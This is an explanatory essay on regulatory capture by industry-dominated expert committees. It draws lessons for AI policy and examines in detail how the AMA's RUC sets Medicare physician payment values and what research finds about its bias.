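# Industry-heavy expert committees in AI regulation and the record of Medicare's payment committee

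## Why regulators rely on the industries they regulate, and what capture means

Government agencies often have to settle technical matters that the industries they regulate understand better than they do. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has to set a price for a colonoscopy, and the doctors who perform colonoscopies know how long one takes. The European Union has to specify what adequate testing of an AI system involves, and many of the people who have tested the largest systems work for the companies that sell them. Governments commonly rely on a committee to draft or recommend the rule, and many of its members come from the industry. The danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, whether or not anyone intends it.

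The best-measured committee of this kind is the AMA/Specialty Society Relative Value Scale Update Committee, or RUC, a private group of doctors that has advised Medicare on the value of physicians' services since 1991. The committees that write AI standards and advise governments on AI are much newer, and most of them produce text instead of prices.

Agencies have decent reasons to rely on industry. The legal scholar Reiss (2014) points out that industry usually has information no one else has, and shares it more readily when the regulator is friendly. Voluntary compliance also costs less than enforcement and can work better. An agency that shut industry out would be setting prices and safety requirements without much of the information it needs.

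Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws the opposite lesson from the same shortage of knowledge. Legislators who know little about AI turn to the companies for help, so the largest companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would therefore pass very few AI-specific laws and leave most disputes to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. That would remove the committee but not the shortage of knowledge, since a court deciding whether a developer was careless also needs somebody to explain what careful development looks like.

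### What counts as capture

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries have a use for the state because it can coerce people in ways that firms cannot. Stigler listed four things an industry might want: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Cash is usually the least attractive because new firms enter to share it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

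Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to have much reason to study the matter, while the firms have a great deal at stake. Carrigan and Coglianese explain this logic and its weak points in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and his evidence was thin. The best of it was that in the early 1930s, when every state limited truck weights, the limits were tighter where railroads ran shorter hauls, the business in which trucks competed hardest with them. But states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so legislatures that cared only about public safety might have set similar limits. A few years after Stigler published his theory, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industries hold on to their barriers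 to competition.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the policy historian David Moss (2014) complain that scholars and pundits still treat a plausible story of capture as a proven one. Their main example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that regulated railroads would come to share the railroads' view. The letter contains only an interested party's prediction and no information about what the commission later did, yet people have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

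Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* praises for its precision, covers regulation that "consistently or repeatedly" departs from the public interest in the industry's favour, through the industry's own intent and action. This is hard to prove, because one has to establish what the public interest required, that the rules repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry brought this about on purpose. The requirement of intent is probably too strict for committees. A panel of surgeons who sincerely overrated the difficulty of surgery would not meet it, yet the public would pay the same inflated prices as if they had done so deliberately. The broader usage of the term therefore does not require intent.

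Capture can also be defined too broadly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, for whom capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. By that definition, a high rate of agreement between an agency and its committee would be enough to show capture, yet an agency would also adopt most of the advice of an excellent committee. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look for some outside measure of whether the advice was right.

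Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to the same 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter call capture "strong" when regulation does the public net harm, and "weak" when it serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is much rarer. The distinction matters for remedies because a weakly captured body is worth repairing, while a strongly captured one may be worse than having none.

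### Interests, information and culture

The simplest form of capture comes from self-interest, when committee members vote for what benefits them or their employers financially. Murray (2022), in *Rate Regulation Revisited*, a review of hospital price regulation, counts bribery and the "revolving door" (officials leaving for jobs in the industry) as this kind of capture. He notes that ethics rules can, at least in theory, address it, for instance by making officials wait before they take such a job.

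Information is harder to police. Even a well-meaning official with no financial stake will reach the industry's conclusion if the industry supplies all the facts. Firms can withhold facts that hurt them, select those that help, or send more material than anyone can read. The official needs a second source, because examining the industry's submission more closely doesn't help much.

Capture can also be cultural, when officials come to see the world as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak developed this idea to explain American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. As ProMarket, an economics publication, summarises it, regulators give more weight to people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. The idea is plausible, but Kwak (2016) acknowledges in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it is hard to prove, because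 every regulatory decision has several causes that could each explain it, and nobody collects data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

Murray describes a possible case of capture in Maryland, where a state commission sets hospital rates. In the early 1990s, the commission set up standing work groups on its methods at the hospital association's request, and the number of groups later grew to 16. Insurers had seats, but the overwhelming majority of attendees came from hospitals. Since 2015, the commission's rates have left hospitals with operating profits of around 8% on regulated services, above the national level. But Maryland also met its cost-growth targets, and the profits alone don't show that the work groups caused them.

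In a committee these routes tend to overlap. The same person may have a financial stake in the answer, supply the only data, and be the most respected figure in the room.

### What kind of committee

How much damage a biased committee can do depends on how its output is used. An advisory panel is a group appointed to advise a government. It has no power to make rules, and a minister can reject its advice. A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose members agree on technical specifications. Nobody has to follow these specifications until a law refers to them or rewards firms for complying, at which point they have much of the effect of public rules.

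The RUC fits neither description well. Formally, it only sends recommendations to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that sets Medicare's fees. Its influence comes from deference, the agency's practice of adopting a committee's recommendations with little or no change. In a checklist of risks, Murray rates advisory bodies as fairly safe because industry gains little by capturing a body that can't enforce anything. That seems right if the agency feels free to refuse a panel's advice, but not if it habitually accepts it. Murray also says that people usually give the RUC as the example of capture in health care.

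The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates some of these groups. It applies to committees that advise the executive branch and include people from outside the federal government. Each must have a charter, a federal official at its meetings, and a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It must announce its meetings, open them to the public unless a specific exemption applies, and make its minutes and papers available. The Act has large gaps. It doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, or people whom an agency consults one at a time instead of asking for a collective view. It also generally doesn't cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee. Most important here, the Act covers only committees that the government establishes or "utilizes", and in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) the Supreme Court read that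 word narrowly. It held that the Act didn't cover the American Bar Association's committee on judicial nominees, although the Justice Department routinely asked for the committee's opinion. So a committee that a profession or industry convenes for itself can advise an agency for decades without having to balance its membership or open its meetings to the public.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

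In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, one of the first systematic accounts of industry influence on AI policy. They held 17 interviews that January and February: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those ten in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many tasks. Each interviewee looked at a table of ways industry might influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most at the time.

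| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials' regard for industry expertise and prestige | 7 |
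| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting formal processes | 1 |

Most of the interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the central danger in Stigler's theory, and one of those thought this was irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when policy has departed from the public interest. Most did not think American AI policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

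These figures record what experts believe. Experts named agenda-setting in fifteen interviews, which shows that people close to the process worry about it, but they didn't identify any rule that came out differently because of it. The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels may well have prompted some of the answers. There is very little about committees in particular, only a warning that too many industry members on standards bodies could make capture easier and a suggestion that some companies might be deliberately stalling those bodies' work.

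In a 2026 study, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing law. They say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. The counts also depend heavily on which articles are included. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

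Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the information route more directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. The citations showed no sign that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate, so some of the work of citing evidence may have moved to them.

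Tran and colleagues conclude that information capture is unlikely to happen through public comments alone. They could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one. Anyone can submit a written comment, but a company with a seat on the committee that writes the first draft has less need to submit a well-sourced one afterwards.

### Four questions to ask of a committee

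Finding out whether a particular committee serves the public or its members requires answering four questions with more specific evidence than the evidence above.

1. Who sits on it, and what do they stand to gain?
2. How far does the authority defer to it? A biased panel that everyone ignores does little harm.
3. What distortion has anyone measured, against a standard that the committee did not supply?
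4. What checks exist, such as independent data, open meetings, or staff able to redo the work?

Medicare's committee is the benchmark because it has produced numerical estimates of the work that medical services take for decades. Researchers can compare those estimates with outside data, such as records of how long operations last, and see whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

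## Who sits on Medicare's payment committee and how it values a service

Until 1992, Medicare paid doctors largely according to what they charged. Specialties that had always charged a lot kept earning a lot, and nobody had to justify paying many times more for an operation than for an office visit. In the 1980s the government funded a study at Harvard University to find a better basis for payment. The economist William Hsiao and colleagues asked doctors to rate the work in a service relative to a familiar service from the same specialty, which was set at 100. They defined work as the time, mental effort, judgement, technical skill, physical effort and stress a service involves. The team then linked the specialties' scales through services that took about the same work in each. By this measure, Medicare had been paying doctors considerably more for operating on patients than for the same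 amount of work spent examining and advising them.

Congress wrote the approach into the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, and the new fee schedule started in 1992. It needed values for thousands of services, and more every year, because new procedures keep changing the list of billing codes. The American Medical Association (AMA), the physicians' organisation that owns those codes, anticipated this need. In 1991 it formed the RUC with the specialty societies, each a professional association for one branch of medicine. *An overview of the RUC process* (AMA, 2026) dates the first recommendation to May 1992, when societies of gynaecologists and radiologists proposed a value for threading a catheter into a fallopian tube. Medicare accepted it. The committee's volunteer members have since submitted more than 8,000 recommendations.

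### How a value becomes a fee

Medicare gives each service points, called relative value units (RVUs), for the resources it takes. They come in three kinds. Physician work makes up 50.9% of the total on average, practice expense (staff, equipment, rent) 44.8%, and malpractice insurance 4.3%. CMS adjusts each for local costs with a geographic index, adds them up and multiplies by a dollar amount, the conversion factor:

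> Fee = [(work RVUs × work index) + (practice expense RVUs × practice expense index) + (malpractice RVUs × malpractice index)] × conversion factor

For 2026, the conversion factor is $33.4009 for most doctors and $33.5675 for those who take part in certain alternative payment schemes (McDermott+, *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Takeaways*, 2025).

The RUC mainly recommends work values, though it also recommends times and lists of supplies. The work value makes up half of the fee and also affects the other half, because CMS allocates some of the practice expense and malpractice units in proportion to it. It also affects payments outside Medicare, since state Medicaid programmes and many other insurers use the same scale.

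The law holds total spending roughly fixed when values change. If revaluations would move Medicare's spending on physicians by more than $20 million in a year, CMS has to offset them, usually through the conversion factor. For example, if Medicare expects to pay for a billion units at $33.40 each, and increases for surgeons add 10 million units, CMS has to lower the conversion factor to about $33.07 to keep spending at $33.4 billion. A family doctor whose services kept their old values then earns about 1% less for each one.

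The threshold is very small compared with the sums involved, and doctors would like it raised. The American College of Cardiology reported in *CMS Releases 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to raise it to $53 million.

This rule, budget neutrality, makes the RUC unusual among industry committees because doctors can't all gain from higher work values. One specialty's increase comes out of everyone else's fees, whereas an import quota could enrich every oil refiner in Stigler's example at once. The main risk to the public is therefore wrong relative prices, which reward doctors for providing too much of some services and too little of others.

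### The members

The RUC has 32 seats, and 29 of them carry a vote.

| Seat | Number | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent seats for specialties | 22 | 22 |
| Rotating seats, internal medicine subspecialties | 2 | 2 |
| Rotating seat, primary care | 1 | 1 |
| Rotating seat, any other specialty | 1 | 1 |
| American Medical Association | 1 | 1 |
| American Osteopathic Association | 1 | 1 |
| Health professionals other than physicians | 1 | 1 |
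| Chair | 1 | 0 |
| CPT Editorial Panel, which writes the billing codes | 1 | 0 |
| Chair of the practice expense subcommittee | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the 22 permanent seats belong to surgical specialties: cardiothoracic, general, orthopaedic and plastic surgery, neurosurgery, ophthalmology, otolaryngology and urology. The AMA says the specialties with seats include those that the national board of specialties recognises, those with many doctors in patient care and those that account for a large share of Medicare's spending. The last consideration makes sense if the aim is to have experts on the services Medicare buys most, but it also favours the specialties with the most money at stake.

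According to the AMA's *Composition of the RVS Update Committee (RUC)*, the societies nominate their own representatives, subject to approval under the committee's rules, and the AMA's board chooses the chair and the AMA's member. Rotating seats last two years. In early 2026, rheumatology, hospital medicine, hand surgery and primary care held the rotating seats.

Nobody on the committee represents patients, taxpayers, employers or insurers. For its billing-code panel, the AMA already takes nominations of physicians from a wider range of groups, including insurers' and hospitals' associations.

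Most of the argument about seats has been over primary care, whose doctors earn most of their income from visits. In 2011, when six Georgia doctors sued over Medicare's use of the committee, 3 of its 29 members represented primary care, according to Klepper (2013) in *The RUC, Health Care Finance's Star Chamber, Remains Untouchable*. That was 10% of the seats, while about 30% of American physicians worked in primary care. The committee then added two primary care seats, as reported in Becker's *Two Primary Care Seats Added to AMA's Physician Pay Panel*. One of them was the rotating seat.

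The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the US government, made a fresh count in a 2025 report. They put primary care at 19% of the seats, compared with 24.4% of the workforce and 35% of all patient visits. The RUC objected, and Medical Economics' *New report mischaracterizes process for determining Medicare physician reimbursement, RUC says* sets out its reply: primary care physicians held eight of the 29 voting seats, or 28%. (The 29 in Klepper's count was the whole committee of the time. The RUC's 29 leaves out the three members who can't vote.)

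Much of the disagreement is about who counts as primary care. The RUC counts eight members: those for internal medicine, family medicine, paediatrics, geriatrics, the primary care rotating seat, obstetrics and gynaecology, the AMA and the American Osteopathic Association. Primary care doctors held the AMA and osteopathic seats, but the published composition doesn't reserve either for them, and obstetrician-gynaecologists also perform surgery. Without those three, primary care has five of 29 votes, or 17%. The seats are less lopsided than in 2011, but primary care reaches its share of the workforce only on a generous count.

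The RUC also argues that 21 of its 29 voting members come from specialties that get most of their Medicare charges from visits and similar services. A neurologist who votes down the value of an office visit is voting against other neurologists' income too. The point is fair, but budget neutrality weakens it. When visit values rise, the conversion factor falls, so a specialty gains only if visits make up a larger share of its income than of Medicare's total physician spending. Getting most of one's charges from visits isn't quite the same test, and a specialty that earns a good deal from procedures gains much less than family medicine does.

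Yul Ejnes, an internist who served as the alternate for the new primary care seat, offered a different defence in a 2013 column for KevinMD, a website for physicians. He described the RUC as a technical committee that estimates how much work a service takes a doctor. In his view, it should not raise a value because the country is short of family doctors, or lower one because an operation does patients little good. After three meetings, he still couldn't tell members' specialties from their comments.

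The distribution of seats matters because valuing a service is only partly a technical question. Members also have to judge how intense an hour of surgery is compared with an hour of managing somebody's diabetes, and their answer may well depend on which of the two they do for a living. The voting rule offers some protection. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the members, which is 20 votes if all 29 take part, so ten can block one. The eight primary care physicians on the RUC's own list would be two votes short of blocking a recommendation by themselves, as would the eight permanent surgical members.

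### From a billing code to a fee

For 2027, CMS set out to value new billing codes for replacing and repairing the tricuspid valve, one of the heart's four valves. Replacing it without open surgery is a recent procedure. The process for any such code begins with the CPT Editorial Panel, which meets three times a year to add, revise and delete codes. There are more than 10,000 codes in all.

The RUC's staff then ask the specialty societies whether they are interested in the code. About 125 societies have an adviser to the committee. A society can survey its members and propose a value, comment in writing on another society's proposal, or take no action because its members don't perform the service. The societies that propose a value are therefore the ones whose members will bill for the service.

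They must survey at least 30 practising physicians. Respondents read a description of the service and a typical patient, then estimate how long the service takes, how intense it is and what its work value should be. The specialty's own committee chooses 10 to 20 services that already have values for respondents to use as reference points. The method derives from Hsiao's, but these respondents know that their answers will help to set their own fees. Becker's *How CMS' proposal challenges AMA's role in setting pay rates* reports criticism that the surveys are small and voluntary, and the AMA's reply that academic researchers helped to develop them.

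The RUC and CMS can choose different values from the same range of survey answers. For a new code covering drug-coated balloons, which open narrowed heart arteries, the RUC recommended the median. CMS proposed the 25th percentile, the value that three-quarters of respondents had matched or exceeded. ACC complained that this would value the new procedure below ordinary balloon angioplasty.

When several societies have an interest in a code, the RUC encourages them to agree on one proposal, which their advisers then defend at a meeting. The radiologist Madelene Lewis described her first meeting in a column for the American College of Radiology. The practice expense subcommittee spent the first day reviewing the equipment and supplies that societies had listed for each service. Before the full committee, the advisers had to explain the procedures as well as argue for the numbers, because many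 members didn't know them. The advisers had anticipated objections and prepared for them. Officials from CMS also attended and often asked questions. Although members cross-examine the advisers, much of what they know about an unfamiliar service comes from the specialty that will be paid for it.

The committee can adopt the proposal, change it or send it back. Difficult cases go to a smaller group, the Facilitation Committee. Once two-thirds of the members agree, the recommendation goes to CMS, whose medical officers review it. CMS publishes its proposed values in July, takes public comments for 60 days and issues the final rule around the start of November. The new fees apply from January 1. For 2027, CMS released the proposal on July 14, 2026, and announced the final rule on November 4.

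CMS proposed lower values for the tricuspid codes than the RUC had recommended. For replacing the valve, it proposed 17.52 work units, 28% below the RUC's 24.38, according to *2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Released*. That document comes from the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, whose members perform such procedures.

Old codes go through the same steps when someone asks for a review. Federal law requires CMS to review every value at least once every five years. In 2006, after the commission that advises Congress on Medicare urged CMS to look harder for mistakes, the RUC set up the Relativity Assessment Workgroup to search for values that might be wrong. The workgroup screens for warning signs, such as a service's use doubling in five years, or a service moving from hospital wards to outpatient clinics, which may mean it has become easier.

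### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

The RUC tries to separate the physicians who present proposals from those who judge them. A society with a seat on the committee must send a physician other than its member to present its proposals. The RUC told Medical Economics that members may not speak on issues related to their own specialty. In 2013 Ejnes said that members had to recuse themselves from items that affected them directly. He also described a conflict-of-interest policy that covered members, advisers and the doctors who answered the surveys.

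These rules address the obvious case of a cardiologist judging a cardiology fee. They can do less about a surgeon who judges another surgeon's operation knowing that a similar one of their own will come up for review next year. Budget neutrality also gives every member a stake in every code, though usually a very small one. The AMA itself does not see the committee entirely as a neutral jury. The same booklet that separates advocates from evaluators says that the RUC has created "the best possible advocate for physician payment", namely physicians.

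The committee's secrecy has drawn as much criticism as its allocation of seats. Klepper wrote that outsiders could attend meetings only if the chair invited them and they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Ejnes defended confidentiality, arguing that it protects members from pressure by their own societies and by companies with an interest in the result. A surgeon, for example, might support a higher value for office visits in private but hesitate if colleagues could look up the vote.

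Both arguments are about individual votes, so they give little reason to withhold the survey results or the minutes. Disclosure has improved, although people dispute by how much. The National Academies wrote that the RUC only sometimes published its survey data, recommendations, minutes and voting, at the discretion of the AMA's president. The RUC called this incorrect and said that all four were online. Publishing all four lets outsiders check a recommendation against the survey behind it, and Ejnes's surgeon would still be safe as long as the published votes were totals without names.

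### A cut for the cardiologists

In people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, blood clots tend to form in a small pouch of the heart called the left atrial appendage. A clot that escapes can cause a stroke. To prevent this, a cardiologist can close off the pouch with a device delivered through a catheter. In 2025 Medicare gave this procedure 14.00 work units.

The Relativity Assessment Workgroup had already selected the procedure for review in 2024, and the societies concerned surveyed their members that April. ACC, SCAI and the Heart Rhythm Society had asked the RUC to wait because several of the most comparable procedures were themselves under review and could not go on the list of reference services. The societies feared that respondents would have too few services to compare the procedure with. The RUC went ahead and recommended 10.25 units, a cut of 27%.

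ACC's *CMS Reduces LAAO Value in Proposed 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2025) gives the cardiologists' side. They met CMS twice and urged it to keep the old value for the procedure (LAAO), or to borrow one from a comparable service until someone could do a proper survey. SCAI's *LAAO Reimbursement Reduction Proposed in 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2025) adds that the society also objected strongly within the RUC. CMS still proposed 10.25 in July 2025 and adopted it that autumn, according to ACC's *CMS Releases 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*.

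The effect of the new work value on the fee is easy to work out:

> (14.00 − 10.25) × $33.40 = 3.75 × $33.40 ≈ $125 less per procedure, before geographic adjustment

The cardiologists stood to lose about twice that because CMS was also making other changes. While the rule was still a proposal, the ACC estimated what Medicare would pay for the procedure in 2027.

| Relative value units | 2025 | 2027, as estimated in 2025 | Change |
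|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 14.00 | 9.99 | −4.01 |
| Practice expense | 5.73 | 2.52 | −3.21 |
| Malpractice | 3.14 | 2.40 | −0.74 |
| Total | 22.87 | 14.91 | −7.96 |

At the 2026 conversion factor, the fall of 7.96 units is worth about $266. The RUC's recommendation directly accounts for 3.75 units. It also accounts for some of the fall in the other two rows, because those values depend partly on the work value. CMS cut another 0.26 units through an "efficiency adjustment", a 2.5% reduction to nearly all services whose codes aren't defined by time. Most of the fall in practice expense came from a decision to pay less towards doctors' overheads when they work in hospitals. CMS spreads reductions this large over two years, so the proposal for 2026 cut the total by 19% and left the rest for 2027.

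Budget neutrality sends the savings to other doctors. The conversion factor rose by 3.26% for 2026. Most of that came from an increase Congress had passed, but ACC attributes part of it to cuts in payment for other services. The savings from a single procedure are spread over the whole fee schedule, so, as Ejnes observed in 2013, specialists notice at once when their procedures lose value, but everyone else gains too little to notice.

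The cardiologists' complaint deserves some weight. A survey that works by comparison needs good comparisons, and by ACC's account the societies asked for a delay before they knew the result, which makes their objection more persuasive. But their members had a lot to lose, and the remedies they suggested would all have left the value higher. The societies surveyed the procedure again for the RUC's meeting in January 2026, but this doesn't seem to have helped, since in July CMS proposed cutting the work value by a further 10% for 2027.

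In this case the committee cut a specialty's value over that specialty's protest, which suggests that it does not simply approve whatever its members ask for. Cuts are not rare. By the AMA's count, the RUC's search for wrong values has covered 2,957 codes, and the committee recommended lower values for 1,123, deletion for 554, and higher values for only 338. The AMA says this work has moved more than $5 billion a year from some services to others.

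Still, the committee's willingness to cut a value is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Cardiology has one permanent seat, and under budget neutrality nearly all the other members gain slightly when cardiology's fees fall. Self-interest could therefore lead the committee to cut a value as easily as to raise it, and 10.25 might be too low, as the cardiologists believe, or still too high.

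## What the committee has done to Medicare's prices

It is hard to judge the RUC from one disputed procedure, but with thousands of decisions, researchers can ask the narrower question of whether specialties that resemble the committee's members get higher values than specialties that don't. The economists Chan and Dickstein found that they do in *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Their earlier working paper, *Industry Input in Policymaking* (2018), explains the method and puts dollar figures on the result.

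### Affiliation and prices

Chan and Dickstein worked from the database that RUC members use to prepare for votes. For each proposal from 1992 to 2013, it lists the service, the societies that proposed a value, the value they asked for, the value the committee recommended and the survey results. The two researchers could use 4,423 of these proposals.

They then needed a measure of how closely the proposers' interests matched the members'. Asking whether members perform the procedure themselves would be too narrow. A hand surgeon on the committee may never operate on a spine, but hand surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons have many other procedures in common, so the hand surgeon has some reason to support an orthopaedic proposal for a spinal operation. Chan and Dickstein therefore compared everything that two specialties do. For each specialty, they worked out what share of its services fell under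 each of 11,252 billing codes. Two specialties with identical shares would gain or lose the same percentage of their income from any change in prices. The further apart the shares, the lower the affiliation:

> affiliation between A and B = −√[sum over all services of (A's share − B's share)²]

Suppose that half of specialty A's services are office visits and half are one operation, while specialty B's are half office visits and half a different operation. Their affiliation is −√(0.5² + 0.5²), or about −0.71. A third specialty that bills only for a service of its own has an affiliation with A of −√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about −1.22. A and B are closer because both bill for office visits.

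A proposal can have several sponsors, so Chan and Dickstein measured how close each committee member's specialty was to the nearest sponsor's, then averaged these scores across members to get the proposal's affiliation. Adding a sponsor can therefore raise a proposal's affiliation but not lower it. Internists score high because surgeons also bill for office visits. Pathologists score low, as do emergency physicians, who have their own codes for visits.

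But specialties close to the committee may simply do harder work. To rule this out, Chan and Dickstein needed to compare similar services that had reached the committee with different degrees of affiliation. Only about 4% of the variation in affiliation came from changes in the committee's membership, and nearly all the rest came from differences in who sponsored the proposal. As many as a dozen specialties may be eligible to sponsor a typical service, but 98% of proposals had five sponsors or fewer. Surveys and presentations cost money, and a society was less likely to join a proposal when the same meeting was considering another service it had more reason to sponsor. So two services performed by the same mix of doctors could have different sponsors for reasons unrelated to how hard the work was.

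Chan and Dickstein compared proposals from the same meeting. They controlled for how much of each service 64 specialties performed, the service's previous value, the time reported in the survey, the patients' characteristics and the wording of the billing code. An increase of one standard deviation in affiliation raised the recommended value by 10.1% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 16%). Going from the 10th percentile of affiliation to the 90th raised it by 17%. For a procedure worth 14 work units, a 10% difference is about $47 at the 2026 conversion factor.

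This result would be misleading if extra societies tended to join proposals for services that deserved high values. Chan and Dickstein could predict a service's value very well from its characteristics, but the predicted value didn't help to explain which societies had joined, once they allowed for who performed the service. Societies didn't seem to wait for friendlier meetings either. The effect remained when they adjusted for the number of sponsors and when they calculated affiliation in 49 other ways. Some unmeasured feature of the services could still explain it, but by their estimate that feature would have to matter almost four times as much as everything they had measured.

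A more charitable explanation is that members understand work like their own and underestimate how hard other work is, though the distinction makes no difference to the doctors who lose income. Chan and Dickstein reply that an unbiased committee would correct for this if it knew it tended to undervalue unfamiliar services. But the committee would have to discover its average error, which is difficult without outside data, and the RUC has used very little. Still, most of the variation came from the sponsors rather than from changes in what the members knew, so bias remains the more likely explanation.

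### How much money moves

The published article's abstract gives the 10% but no dollar figure. The dollar amounts come from the working papers and depend heavily on what is counted. Chan and Dickstein calculated what would happen if every proposal had the same affiliation and Medicare's budget stayed fixed. They also calculated what would happen if each specialty had seats in proportion to its number of physicians.

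| Change | Money counted | Work payments in Medicare | All physician payments in Medicare | Medicare and private insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal affiliation | Moved between services | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Equal affiliation | Moved between specialties | – | $1.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Seats by number of physicians | Moved between services | $230 million | $450 million | – |

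All these amounts are annual. Less money moves between specialties than between services because a specialty can gain on one service and lose on another. The last column assumes that private insurers would change their prices in the same proportion as Medicare. A 2017 version, Chan and Dickstein's *Price-setting by Committee in Medicare*, gives $1.9 billion, which agrees with the later figure for services. When the 2018 paper came out, a press release from NYU Stern, Dickstein's business school, used the $13.4 billion figure, while the AMA's article about it used $1.3 billion. Both are correct, but the $1.3 billion, which is 1.9% of the specialties' revenue, better shows how much Medicare income they gain or lose through affiliation.

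If affiliation were equal, emergency medicine would gain the most revenue, 17%, and infectious disease would lose the most, 5.8%. Internists and family doctors would lose a little, because they currently benefit from sharing so many services with committee members.

Reallocating the seats would have only about a fifth of the effect, and it would often move money in the opposite direction. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to four and gain less than 1% in revenue. This is a reason to doubt plans to reform the RUC mainly by changing who sits on it.

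### What Medicare may get in return

Chan and Dickstein also asked why a government would want advice from a biased committee. Their answer distinguishes two kinds of information. Hard information is evidence that others can check, such as a survey of how long an operation takes. Soft information is a claim that nobody can easily check, such as a surgeon's statement that one operation is more difficult than another.

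A sceptical committee gives a society good reason to collect hard evidence. It is less useful for soft information, because the society expects the committee to discount what it says and has more reason to exaggerate. A friendly committee wants roughly the same outcome as the society, so the society can be franker. In Chan and Dickstein's model, the government therefore sometimes does best with a partly biased committee, though never one more biased than the society. A neutral committee is best if the societies are biased enough, and it becomes more attractive as hard evidence gets cheaper to collect. Since they wrote, hospitals' electronic records have made operating times fairly cheap to collect.

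The surveys fit the first part of this theory. Proposals with affiliation one standard deviation higher had about 33% fewer doctors surveyed per society and 41% fewer respondents. This is probably partly because societies that sponsor a proposal together share the work, and proposals with more sponsors also tend to have higher affiliation. When Chan and Dickstein compared proposals with the same number of sponsors, the differences shrank to about 15% and 8%, and the 8% difference could have been due to chance.

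Chan and Dickstein used private insurers' prices to assess the overall quality of information, comparing each service with its own past prices. When Medicare's price changed by 1% after a RUC decision on a proposal with low affiliation, insurers' prices moved by about 0.52%. The figure was 0.64% for proposals with high affiliation and 0.33% after large price changes that didn't come from a RUC decision. Chan and Dickstein take this to mean that insurers find the committee's prices more informative, especially when the committee and the proposers are close. One RUC member told them that insurance administrators sometimes ask doctors they trust, often friends, whether a price seems reasonable.

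In a 2020 working paper on Medicare, Michael Dickstein of NYU Stern and David Chan also write that insurers appear to anticipate the bias and pay somewhat less for services whose prices came from a more affiliated committee. Their evidence for this is weak, because the discount appears when different services are compared but almost vanishes when each service is compared with its own past.

Insurers' behaviour is indirect evidence of accuracy at best. Chan and Dickstein argue that if insurers were only copying Medicare, they would copy all its price changes equally. But the changes that don't come from the RUC include shifts in where patients receive care and adjustments to the conversion factor, and an insurer may have no reason to follow those. The gap between proposals with high and low affiliation is better evidence, but it is fairly small, and specialties with many allies on the committee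 may also be good at bargaining with insurers. Showing that the prices are more accurate would require comparing them with the work itself.

### A trade-off between bias and precision

The argument for accepting some bias doesn't depend on insurers. As Chan put it to Medical Xpress (2018), a price that is unbiased but very imprecise may be worse than a biased one. Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth, which combines both faults:

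> mean squared error = bias² + standard deviation²

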